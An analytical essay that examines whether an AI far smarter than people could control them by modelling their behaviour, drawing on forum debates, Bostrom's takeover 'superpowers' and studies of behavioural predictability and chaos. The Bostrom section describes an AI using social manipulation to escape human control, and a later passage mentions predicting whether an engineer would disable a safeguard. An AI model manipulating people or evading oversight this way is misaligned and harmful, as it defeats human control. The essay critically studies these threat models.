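# Could a Smarter System Control People by Modelling Their Behaviour, and Is Novelty a Defence?

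## The claim and the argument behind it

People who write about the risks of advanced AI have long worried that a machine far more capable than any human could control people without weapons. One argument for this is that human behaviour repeats itself. People shop, vote, trust and quarrel in patterns, and a clever enough machine could learn those patterns and use them. One reply is that people would be safe if they behaved in ways the machine could not have learned in advance, but that hardly anyone could keep this up.

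Both come in pieces, scattered over forum posts, a wiki, a few papers and one well-known book. Put in order, the argument has three premises:

1. Human behaviour has regularities.
2. Anything sufficiently smarter than people could learn those regularities.
3. Whoever has learned them can control people.

The reply goes like this:

- (a) A model gives no means of steering behaviour that lies outside it.
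- (b) Nothing else protects people.
- (c) Constant novelty costs too much.

The reply is odd because someone who accepts all six statements ends up about as pessimistic as before, believing that a defence exists but is too demanding for anyone to use. To resist the conclusion, a critic has to deny one of the numbered premises, find some protection other than novelty, or show that a little novelty gives a lot of protection. Premise 3 also conflicts somewhat with (a). It sets no limit on the control that a learned model gives, while (a) confines that control to whatever the model covers, so anyone who accepts (a) has already weakened premise 3.

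### A shop and a regular customer

People in this debate often use "predict", "influence", "steer" and "control" interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement. The example of a bakery is enough to show how the four words differ.

A woman comes into a bakery at about eight on weekdays. Nine mornings out of ten she orders coffee, otherwise tea, and she rarely buys a bun. These habits are regularities, meaning stable relations between a person's situation and history and what the person does. The baker has a behavioural model of her in his head, which could be written as a function that takes her situation and history and returns probabilities for her next action. When he uses it to start the coffee as she crosses the road, he is predicting her order, and his guess doesn't change what she orders.

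Influence means changing the probability of an action, and it requires neither a model nor a purpose. For example, a leak influences a customer if it forces the baker to move the buns next to the till and the customer then buys one on two mornings in ten instead of one.

Steering is using a model of a person's behaviour to choose influences meant to move them towards a set goal. The baker wants to sell buns and has noticed that she gives in to the smell when she isn't running late, so he times a tray for five to eight. The smell, price and position of the buns are his controlled inputs, the parts of what she sees or receives that he can set. He is steering in a closed loop if he watches what she does each morning and adjusts the next morning's offer, and in an open loop if he prints a month of coupons and never looks at the results.

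Control requires much more than prediction. It is the power to reliably bring about a chosen action, whatever else happens to the person. The baker would control her bun-buying if she kept buying buns even after her doctor advised her to avoid sugar, her working hours changed and a cheaper bakery opened next door. He has nothing like that power, however good his guesses about coffee are.

Let *y* be the action the baker wants her to take, *x* an input he can set, and *d* everything else that might happen to her. Steering means choosing the *x* that maximises P(*y* | do(*x*)), where do(*x*) means that the baker sets *x* himself instead of waiting for it to occur. Steering can succeed by raising the probability of *y* only from 0.1 to 0.2. Control requires P(*y* | do(*x*), *d*) to stay near 1 for every *d* that might occur, though he can change *x* in response to *d*.

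Influencing people also requires knowing what effect an action will have on them. Suppose the customer orders her occasional tea on mornings when she carries an umbrella. The umbrella predicts tea, but handing her one will not sell any, because cold weather causes both. Commenters discussed this distinction under *prediction and capacity to represent*, a 2014 post by the blogger sbenthall on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Ilya Shpitser wrote that prediction needs only a good statistical model of the observations. Richard Kennaway answered that this holds only for a predictor who never interacts with the agent, because interacting is intervening, which requires a causal model. Another commenter gave a car as a middle case, since he knew what the pedals did but could not have built an engine. So a controller (from here on, any system that tries to make people act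 as it wants, whatever it is made of) may need only causal knowledge of inputs and outputs, with little idea of what happens in between. Records of what people did when left alone will not always provide that causal knowledge.

### Intelligence as the ability to predict

In the original post, sbenthall said that a predictor can predict an agent only if it can observe the agent and represent the agent's internal structure. By that standard, people mostly cannot predict one another, and sbenthall treated this as the source of human freedom. He ended by asking whether a powerful enough machine could represent people's internal structure. Readers objected that anyone can predict when birds will migrate without knowing anything about the birds' internal structure.

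The sequel, *more on predicting agents*, accepted the correction. It no longer required knowledge of the agent's internals, only observations and the capacity to model the agent accurately enough. The post suggested a threshold on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities *q* lie from the true ones *p*. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible actions, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A baker who puts the chance of a coffee order at 0.8, when it is really 0.9, is off by about 0.05 bits. One who treats the order as a coin toss is off by about 0.53 bits. How small the divergence must be depends on how the predictor intends to use the prediction, which the post also allowed for.

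The post then suggested that one way to compare the intelligence of two agents is to ask which can predict the other. In its example, an agent A acts according to some polynomial of degree *k*, and a predictor P watches A and can represent polynomials of degree *j*. P can in principle predict A perfectly if *j* is greater than *k*, but will mostly run into cases it gets wrong if *j* is smaller.

Any *k* + 1 exact observations at different inputs fix a polynomial of degree *k*, so three points determine a parabola, and *j* equal to *k* is enough. If *j* is less than *k*, subtracting P's guess from A's true function leaves a polynomial of degree *k*, which can be zero at no more than *k* inputs. A predictor limited to straight lines therefore agrees with a parabola at two points at most and is wrong everywhere else. The error may be small, though, because a straight line follows a curve quite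 well over a short stretch, and some predictions don't need to be more accurate than that. The example also assumes that A follows one fixed rule and that P observes it without noise, neither of which is true of bakery customers.

The post also considered speed, since a prediction that arrives after the action is useless. It concluded that an agent may hold a "decisive strategic advantage" if it can predict another agent that cannot predict it.

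One commenter pointed out that if being hard to predict makes an agent hard to outsmart, then nothing is smarter than a true random number generator, which has no intelligence. The commenter added that acting more randomly makes an agent worse at getting what it wants, and so less intelligent in the ordinary sense. Even without randomness, an agent can predict well and still fail. For example, Alice may foresee every move Bob makes, think his strategy is worse than hers, and lose by following her own. Prediction may still be a useful ability to compare, but it is a poor definition of "smarter", and premise 2 depends on that word.

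Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* gave the contest a more careful mathematical form. In each round of his game, an evader and a predictor each choose a zero or a one, having seen all of the other's earlier choices. The predictor wins the round if the symbols match, and the evader wins if they differ. Hibbard proved that for any computable, increasing limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually stops making errors against any evader that runs within the limit. The predictor works by brute force. It runs longer and longer lists of possible evader programs, discards those that don't fit the evader's past choices, and uses the first remaining program to make its prediction. Each wrong program ahead of the right one can cause only a limited number of errors before the predictor discards it.

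The proof also works with the roles swapped, giving an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side can simulate the other, and Hibbard read the game as an arms race over computing resources. He also pointed out that the universal predictor in the proof needs too much computing time for anyone to build it in this universe. For smaller players, he ran software experiments in which both sides learned from lookup tables, and the winner's table grew while the loser's shrank. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources and kept them, but more frequent random choices made the contest stable.

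In the theory, an evader that chooses between zero and one truly at random, with equal probability, wins half the rounds against any opponent. An evader that uses a pseudo-random algorithm, which only looks random, loses to an opponent with enough computing power. The theorem is fairly strong support for the "could learn" part of premise 2, but rather weak support for applying it to people, who are not known to be short programs with a complete public record. It does not support premise 3, because the predictor is rewarded only for guessing correctly.

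### From a good model to power over people

*Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online wiki on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), explicitly states that sufficiently sophisticated models of human minds potentially lead to a real-world ability to manipulate people in general. Premise 3 drops the word "potentially", which is worth keeping. Like the baker, the system would model how likely a result Y is given an action X, then choose the X that makes Y likely. The umbrella problem applies if the model has learned only that X and Y occur together. Arbital also classes human psychology as a "rich" domain, where more computing power keeps turning up better options, including some that people would not think of. If so, people cannot list in advance all the ways a controller might try to manipulate them.

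The best-known version of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares humanity's position before such a machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. One chapter describes the skills an AI might use to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary from November 2014, lists six of these "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage actions that further its goals.

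Bostrom calls a skill "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A machine with that level of skill in social manipulation would outdo all the world's advertisers, diplomats and confidence tricksters combined. Premise 3 looks far more plausible for such a machine than for one that is only better than the best of them. But premise 3 attributes to learned patterns alone what Bostrom attributes to a whole set of abilities plus physical means. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of his argument, states the relevant thesis as having "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under control. His argument for catastrophe also needs separate claims about the machine's goals, which neither the premises nor the reply addresses.

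*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He argued that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared with no such effect, and that a supercomputer might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse. Readers of the summary also argued about a machine that wins at trading until it owns a large share of the world's wealth. One replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets for good than accept that. Whether or not governments would do so, premise 3 does not account for people's ability to take away a controller's inputs once they notice it at work.

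### Where the reply comes from

Something close to (a) appears in research on AI systems. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt study how far an observer can predict an AI agent after its environment changes. Such a change, called a distribution shift, puts a model in situations unlike those it learned from. They call the agent "weakly predictable" when the observer can prove that at least one of its available actions is sub-optimal. This is a modest standard, because the observer may be able to rule out one action without knowing which of the others the agent will take. They study machines rather than people, but (a) relies on the same difficulty of predicting behaviour in new circumstances from past behaviour.

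In this debate, novelty means behaviour of a kind that the controller's model does not cover, while randomisation means choosing among known actions with set probabilities. A customer who tosses a coin to choose between coffee and tea is randomising, and the baker can stock both. If she asks him to sell her flour at cost for a school fair, that is novel, because his model of her does not cover such requests.

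The discussion under *more on predicting agents* mixes the two ideas. The post said that an agent would change its goals as its understanding grew, partly to become less predictable to adversaries. Commenters answered that an agent can keep its goals and vary its behaviour, as a player of rock-paper-scissors does. Some writers elsewhere even recommend incoherence, arguing that people with contradictory beliefs are harder to persuade. The remark that randomness gets in the way of an agent's own aims is an early form of (c), though it doesn't settle whether novelty does the same.

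There is much less to cite for (b), the claim that nothing else protects people. It is true in Hibbard's game, but only because the rules limit a player to computing more or choosing at random. The bakery customer can also walk out, ask a friend, or complain to a regulator.

### Which premises carry the weight

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as it stands. People disagree about how much regularity there is, and in which parts of life. One commenter on *more on predicting agents* observed that schooling exists partly to make people predictable and that, for example, a small child asked for two plus two may answer "green", but an adult will not. Another replied that such training works within narrow domains, like arithmetic or the law, but that nothing makes people predictable across all domains.

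How strong a claim premise 2 makes depends on what "smarter" means. If it means "better able to predict", the premise is close to true by definition, and what remains to be shown is that a system so much smarter than people is possible. If it means "better at achieving goals", the premise is a substantive claim about what observation and computing power can achieve, and it could fail wherever human behaviour is noisy, chaotic or poorly recorded.

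The argument depends most on premise 3, which requires a path from a model to causal knowledge, then to inputs that the controller can actually set, and then to results that hold up when circumstances change and people push back. The baker has some causal knowledge and a little control over the inputs. The reply depends most on (b), because a single easy protection that works would refute it, and the burden of constant novelty would then matter much less.

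## How well people's behaviour can be predicted

The bakery customer's coffee order is about as easy to predict as human behaviour gets. The baker watches her make the same small choice at the same hour, and he only has to guess a few minutes ahead. His knowledge of her orders would hardly help him predict whether she will still live in the town in ten years. Premise 1 covers both predictions, so whether it holds depends a lot on what someone wants to predict.

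Four differences explain much of the variation in how well people's behaviour can be predicted. Groups are easier to predict than individuals, because individual surprises partly cancel out. If 1,000 customers a day each order a cup of tea with a probability of 0.1, independently of one another, the shop will sell between about 80 and 120 cups on roughly 19 days out of 20, even though nobody can predict which customers will order one. Habits are easier to predict than rare choices, which leave few past examples to learn from. It is easier to predict what someone will do in the next moment than in a decade, because less can happen in between. Behaviour is also easier to predict in the laboratory than in everyday life, because experimenters limit the options and record every response.

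Even in a simple game, a group's behaviour is easier to predict than an individual's. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) used 8,257 recorded sequences from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, on most of the sequences and tested it on the rest. A small network with two layers of five units matched people's overall cooperation rate almost exactly. It still made errors on individual sequences, with a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the better of two older methods. A group forecast is enough to decide how much tea to buy, but a controller that wants a particular official to sign a document needs to predict what that official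 will do.

### The limit that entropy sets

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, limits how often anyone can guess a customer's order correctly. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible actions, where *p* is the probability of each action, and it is measured in bits. An action that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a customer orders coffee with probability 0.9 and tea with probability 0.1, coffee contributes 0.14 bits and tea 0.33, for a total of 0.47 bits per choice.

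Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. Let Π be the probability that a predictor guesses right, and *N* the number of options. Someone who has heard the guess and wants to know what the customer actually did must still find out whether the guess was right. That is worth *H*(Π) bits, where *H*(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. If the guess was wrong, which happens in a fraction 1 − Π of cases, they must also find out which of the other *N* − 1 options she took, and that is worth at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits. Together these must make up at least the original entropy *S*:

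*S* ≤ *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

For any predictor better than chance, the right-hand side shrinks as Π grows, so a given *S* sets a maximum for Π. With two options, the last term is zero, and an entropy of 0.47 bits allows at most about 90% correct predictions. The baker reaches that limit by guessing coffee every day, so a superintelligence with the same information could do no better.

But more information can raise the limit. If the customer orders tea on every cold morning and no others, a baker who checks the thermometer is always right, and the entropy given the temperature is zero. The order of events can matter just as much. If she has tea on every tenth visit, the entropy calculated from the proportion of visits with tea is still 0.47 bits, but a baker who keeps track of the sequence has no uncertainty left. Entropy therefore limits how accurate any predictor can be with a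 particular set of records. A controller may be able to raise that limit by collecting more records, except perhaps where chaos or people's reactions to the predictions prevent it.

### Where people will be in the next hour

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) applied this bound to people's movements. The researchers used three months of mobile phone billing records from about 10 million users and selected 50,000 who had visited more than two places and called at least once every two hours on average. Each call recorded the nearest tower, which covered about three square kilometres. Because people don't call every hour, a typical user had no recorded location for about 70% of the hours. The researchers therefore estimated what each person's entropy would be with a complete record, and checked the method on 100 users whose location they had for every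 hour. They dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps.

The researchers calculated entropy in three ways for the remaining 45,000 users. The first treated all of a person's places as equally likely and gave about 6 bits for a typical user, equivalent to a random choice among 64 places. The second accounted for how often the person visited each place. The third also accounted for the order and timing of the visits and gave a typical figure of 0.8 bits, equivalent to a choice between fewer than two places. Putting *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64 into Fano's inequality gives a maximum Π of about 0.93. The limits for individual users clustered tightly around that value, and none was below 80%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were just as predictable as people who stayed within a 10-kilometre neighbourhood. When the researchers used only the frequencies of visits, the limit varied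 widely between people and was most often about 30%, so a large share of the predictability came from the order of the visits.

The 93% is easy to mistake for an achieved accuracy, but Song and his colleagues did not set out to predict anyone's movements. They did calculate a floor. A person is in their usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night and dipping around lunchtime and in the early evening. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, found that simple models can get close to the ceiling. They analysed 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire and put the theoretical maximum at up to 88%. Their Markov chain models, which predict the next place from the most recent ones, were right 87% of the time on stationary trajectories and 95% of the time on non-stationary ones. (A maximum for a whole population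 can be lower than the accuracy on part of it.)

Scores of this kind are high largely because people mostly stay put. If a man changes place four times a day, the guess "same place as an hour ago" is right for 20 of the 24 hours, or 83%, but misses every move. *From A to B* (2016), a study of GPS traces from 604 people, noted that the limits above 90% came from work on predicting where people will be in the next time interval. Predicting where someone will go when they do move is harder, and a controller will often care more about that. Resolution also matters, since phone-tower data would not distinguish the bakery from its cheaper rival next door.

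Even after these deductions, the result strongly supports premise 1. A few weeks of records are enough to predict where most people will be at most hours, and people who feel their lives are irregular are barely harder to predict than anyone else.

### What happens to people six years later

Predictions over several years have gone much worse. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict the same outcomes from the same data (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The data covered 4,242 American families who had a child around 2000, with 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age nine. The data included interviews with parents, teachers and the children, psychological tests, and observations in the home.

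The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training. The teams also received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the other half and used them to score the predictions, so a model could not succeed by memorising the data.

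The score was *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for every family scores 0. Among 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and an *R*² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

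The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured at age nine. It predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. The entries' predictions were much closer to each other than to the true outcomes, and combining them barely helped. The error depended mostly on which family a team was predicting, and little on the technique it used. Every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades and on families who were evicted.

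*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports how often each yes-or-no outcome occurred in the training data: 21% for layoffs, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. A model that predicted "no eviction" for every family would therefore be right about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk. The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events, which include most of the events that matter greatly in a life.

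Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 73 people in 40 of the families. They concentrated on the children's grades, for which the best *R*² had been 0.19, and split the expected squared error of a prediction *f*(*X*) into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

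Here *Y* is a child's actual grade average and *X* is everything in the file. The first term measures how much grades vary among children with identical files. The researchers call it irreducible error because no method of learning from the same file can remove it. The second term, learning error, is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for children with that file. Learning error can also be large, because even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible files, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

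The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella was doing well at nine, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. He had been studying in the basement that term and playing video games there, and his grades recovered after his mother banned him from it. Other relevant facts were already true when the children were nine but were missing from their files. For example, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Hennessey's file recorded that she was "not very close" to her mother, but the two had physical fights, and the survey had no stronger option.

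Greater intelligence reduces only the learning error. Better surveillance could have recorded Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights, but not Bella's father's death, which happened after data collection ended. A controller, though, could keep collecting data. It would then learn about the death within days and the basement within weeks, and could revise its forecast each time. The Challenge is good evidence that lives can't be predicted well years ahead from a fixed record, but weaker evidence about a system that updates constantly and only needs to predict what comes next.

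Richer records may also improve prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted these two outcomes from essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did. Everyone in the study was born in Britain in 1958, and the researchers warn that the participants' schooling may not resemble schooling today.

### Choices in the laboratory

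Psychological experiments avoid most of the problems the Challenge teams faced, because participants have few options, little happens between choices, and the record is complete. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) found that a recurrent network predicted choices between two buttons better than standard models of learning did, even for people it had not been trained on. Two of the same researchers later used such networks to steer choices.

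In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, the most ambitious model of this type, which they built to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what 90% of the participants did, and tested it on the other 10%.

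The measure was the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice a person made. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, which is impressive for a single general model, but it still left plenty of uncertainty about each choice.

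Centaur also did fairly well on experiments outside its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option task. In both, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than Llama or a specialised model did. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning, which Binz and his colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data (an error of 1.65 against Llama's 1.92), but its error there was much higher than in the other two experiments.

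Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested what Centaur's predictions depend on. They took the four tasks that it predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the person's string of choices, it still beat them on two. It did best with the original text, so the task description does help, but much of the predictive power seems to come from patterns in the responses themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding count this against Centaur as a model of the mind, but it supports premise 1, because it means that people's choices contain regularities that a machine can use without understanding what the people are doing.

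A more serious objection for a would-be controller comes from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025). Centaur's scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real choices up to that point. Namazova and colleagues also had it generate whole sequences by feeding its own choices back in. In one task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice well in data simulated from a standard learning model. When it generated its own sequences, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. The researchers point out that a model can get most rounds right by repeating the last choice, missing only the switch, just as guessing that someone is where they were an hour ago misses every move.

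They found a similar failure in the horizon task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn. This conflicts somewhat with the original paper, in which Centaur earned about as much as people did in that task and explored in a similar way. A specialised model beat Centaur at both predicting and generating choices on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must infer a hidden rule that changes without notice. That test was not in Centaur's training data. To plan several moves ahead, a controller needs a model that stays realistic when it runs alone, and Centaur does not reliably do that yet.

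Other critics object on theoretical grounds. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether similar output is evidence of a similar mechanism. These objections matter for psychology, but a controller may need only a model of behaviour, at least while people stay in familiar situations.

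### How often people repeat their own answers

A prediction can fail because the model is bad or because the person is inconsistent. To separate the two, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes about 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over four waves. The last wave repeated 17 earlier tasks. Yes-or-no answers counted as a match or a miss, and numerical answers were scored by how close they were to the earlier ones. People's repeated answers scored 81.72% on average.

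Researchers call this kind of figure a noise ceiling and tend to treat it as the best score a model could get. If a person's answer varies for no reason that shows up in any record, a model can't reliably predict which answer will come next. Even a model that perfectly reproduced someone's first set of answers would match their second set only as often as the person did.

A model can, however, score above the repeat rate. If the bakery customer chooses afresh every morning, with a 90% chance of ordering coffee, two of her orders match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a baker who always guesses coffee is right 90% of the time. For choices of this kind, no model's accuracy can exceed the probability of the more likely option in the long run. The repeat rate is somewhat below that limit, but it is still a useful yardstick.

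Binz and colleagues could estimate a ceiling on Centaur's performance for only two experiments. Centaur exceeded both ceilings by a wide margin because it could use patterns across a person's successive answers, which the estimates ignored. When the researchers made it predict each answer separately, its performance fell to roughly half of the ceiling, level with the specialised models. So a large part of its advantage depends on access to the same person's preceding answers.

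The best-known simulation of real individuals also measures accuracy against how often people repeat their own answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had a language model use each transcript to answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched participants' original answers 85% as often as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeat about 80% of their answers, the model got about 68% right (85% of 80%).

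Simulations like these are now called "digital twins". The twins built from the 2,000 Americans' answers scored 72% on questions held back from them, or 88% of the repeat rate. Such figures need to be compared with the score from simple guessing. If a numerical answer loses marks in proportion to its distance from the person's actual answer, always choosing the middle of the scale scores at least 50%, and guessing the average person's answer may score much higher.

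*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a harder test. A large team of social scientists invited the same people back for entirely new studies and compared each person's answers with those of their digital twin. Performance varied by topic and by person, but the twins "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses". The twins had scored respectably on held-back questions, so their failure on new studies is a small example of distribution shift and gives some early support to statement (a) in the reply.

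Research in 2026 has tried to establish what a good twin must get right. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures accuracy separately from two correlations, one across different people's answers to the same question and one across a single person's answers to many questions. Accuracy alone is not enough because, if 80% of people answer yes, twins that always answer yes are 80% accurate but don't show who disagrees. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (September 2026) similarly separates groups from individuals. It compares the average effects of 12 experimental treatments on people and on their twins, and separately measures how closely each twin matches its own human. The number of human participants the twins could replace depends on the individual match, so getting the average effects right is not enough. The standard twins in this data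 set run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind the best now available, so twins built on stronger models might match people more closely.

### Where premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is well supported for crowds, for daily habits, and for a person's next choice when they have recently made many similar ones. Even crude methods predict well in these cases, and a machine with records of the behaviour could exploit the regularities without being smarter than people. A controller that could achieve its goal by shifting average behaviour, for example in buying or voting, might never need to predict what any particular person would do.

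The premise is much weaker for a single person's rare decisions, events years away, and responses to situations unlike anything in the record. The most dramatic scenarios often depend on these, such as whether a certain engineer will disable a safeguard or a certain official will break the law for the first time. There may be no earlier cases to learn from, and a model can be right 94% of the time by predicting that nothing will happen. The six-year failures do not rule out that a system could predict such decisions well by following someone closely until the last minute, but none of the studies so far has shown that one can.

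## What greater intelligence cannot predict

According to premise 2, anything sufficiently smarter than people could learn the regularities in their behaviour. Whether more intelligence would fix a failed prediction depends on why it failed. A predictor limited to straight lines fails on a parabola, but a more capable one would succeed with the same observations. The teams that tried to predict Lola's grades, however, had no record of her neighbour's help. A smarter predictor could deal with missing records only indirectly, for instance by inferring one fact from others or working out what to measure next. Other failures might persist even with perfect modelling and the best instruments that physics allows. The main candidates are chaos, people's reactions to predictions about themselves, and physical uncertainty that nobody can express as probabilities.

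Making better use of existing observations sometimes predicts behaviour at least as well as collecting more. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), discusses a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers predicted which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60% accuracy. Years earlier, Aaronson had written a crude program that guessed whether a user would next type G or H from their previous keystrokes alone, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the experimenters had spaced out the choices to remove patterns like those the program used, but it still shows that a scanner adds less than one might expect.

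### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. In a chaotic system, knowing almost everything can be far worse than knowing everything, because small errors about the starting state grow exponentially. An error δ becomes about δe^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, setting δe^(λ*t*) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon:

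*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A smarter predictor with better instruments can shrink the measurement error δ, but it can't change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because that is a property of the system. The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, so measuring 1,000 times more finely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however good the measurements already were.

In pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to a figure cited in *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post that criticises arguments of this kind. λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6 per collision. If a player knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre, and an error of a centimetre ruins the forecast, the horizon is about 3 collisions. Measuring 1,000 times more finely extends it to about 7, and another factor of 1,000, which brings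 the error down to roughly the width of an atom, extends it to about 11. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the random jostling of molecules prevent anyone from refining the measurement indefinitely.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a LessWrong post by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, introduces their series of posts and reports on what greater intelligence cannot predict. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, so any limit on its abilities also applies to everything weaker. Their standard example is the weather, which simulations predict fairly well for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical averages.

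In relatively simple chaotic systems, a predictor can still get the statistics right, such as how often the ball ends up on the left, and a superintelligence might do this better than people can. But Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics themselves may drift unpredictably over time, or a system may settle into quite different kinds of behaviour depending on tiny differences at the start. In those cases, it may be impossible to get even reliable probabilities.

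### Whether chaos reaches behaviour

To apply to people, the argument needs evidence that chaos in the body affects what they do. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. A controller's ability to predict people depends on whether errors grow all the way from atoms to actions or some orderly level in between stops them. Heninger and Johnson say that such questions are at least partly unsolved, but they think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. On a companion page, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the answer is less clear than it had hoped, but concludes that chaos could occur at nearly every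 level that matters for what people do, from neurons to societies.

The finding that chaos could occur is weak, and other research does not strengthen it much. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis by two neuroscientists at the Japanese institute. They suggest that chaos may help brains work out probabilities, such as how likely an object is to be in each of several places. That would give brains a use for chaos, but the result is about models. The Transmitter's *is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* explains the critical brain hypothesis, which is that a brain works best at the boundary between order and disorder. Too much disorder would resemble sedation, and too much order would resemble a seizure. If the hypothesis is right, it may be evidence against a short prediction horizon, because errors tend to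 grow slowly in a system at the edge of chaos.

Even if neurons behave chaotically, this clearly does not wipe out habits. Phone records show most people in their usual place at most hours, which would not happen if microscopic errors regularly changed where they went. People also correct small deviations, so someone who stumbles on the way to the bakery still arrives and orders coffee. Chaos seems most likely to matter when a person is almost evenly torn between two options and a slight push decides the choice.

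Critics of the series mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed its implications. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the same reasoning would imply that humans cannot make plans, since plans depend on predictions, chaos is common, and chaotic systems are unpredictable. Humans do make plans, partly because they can often manage a system without forecasting it. A commenter on the LessWrong post agreed that nobody could forecast a specific person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said it would be crazy to expect that.

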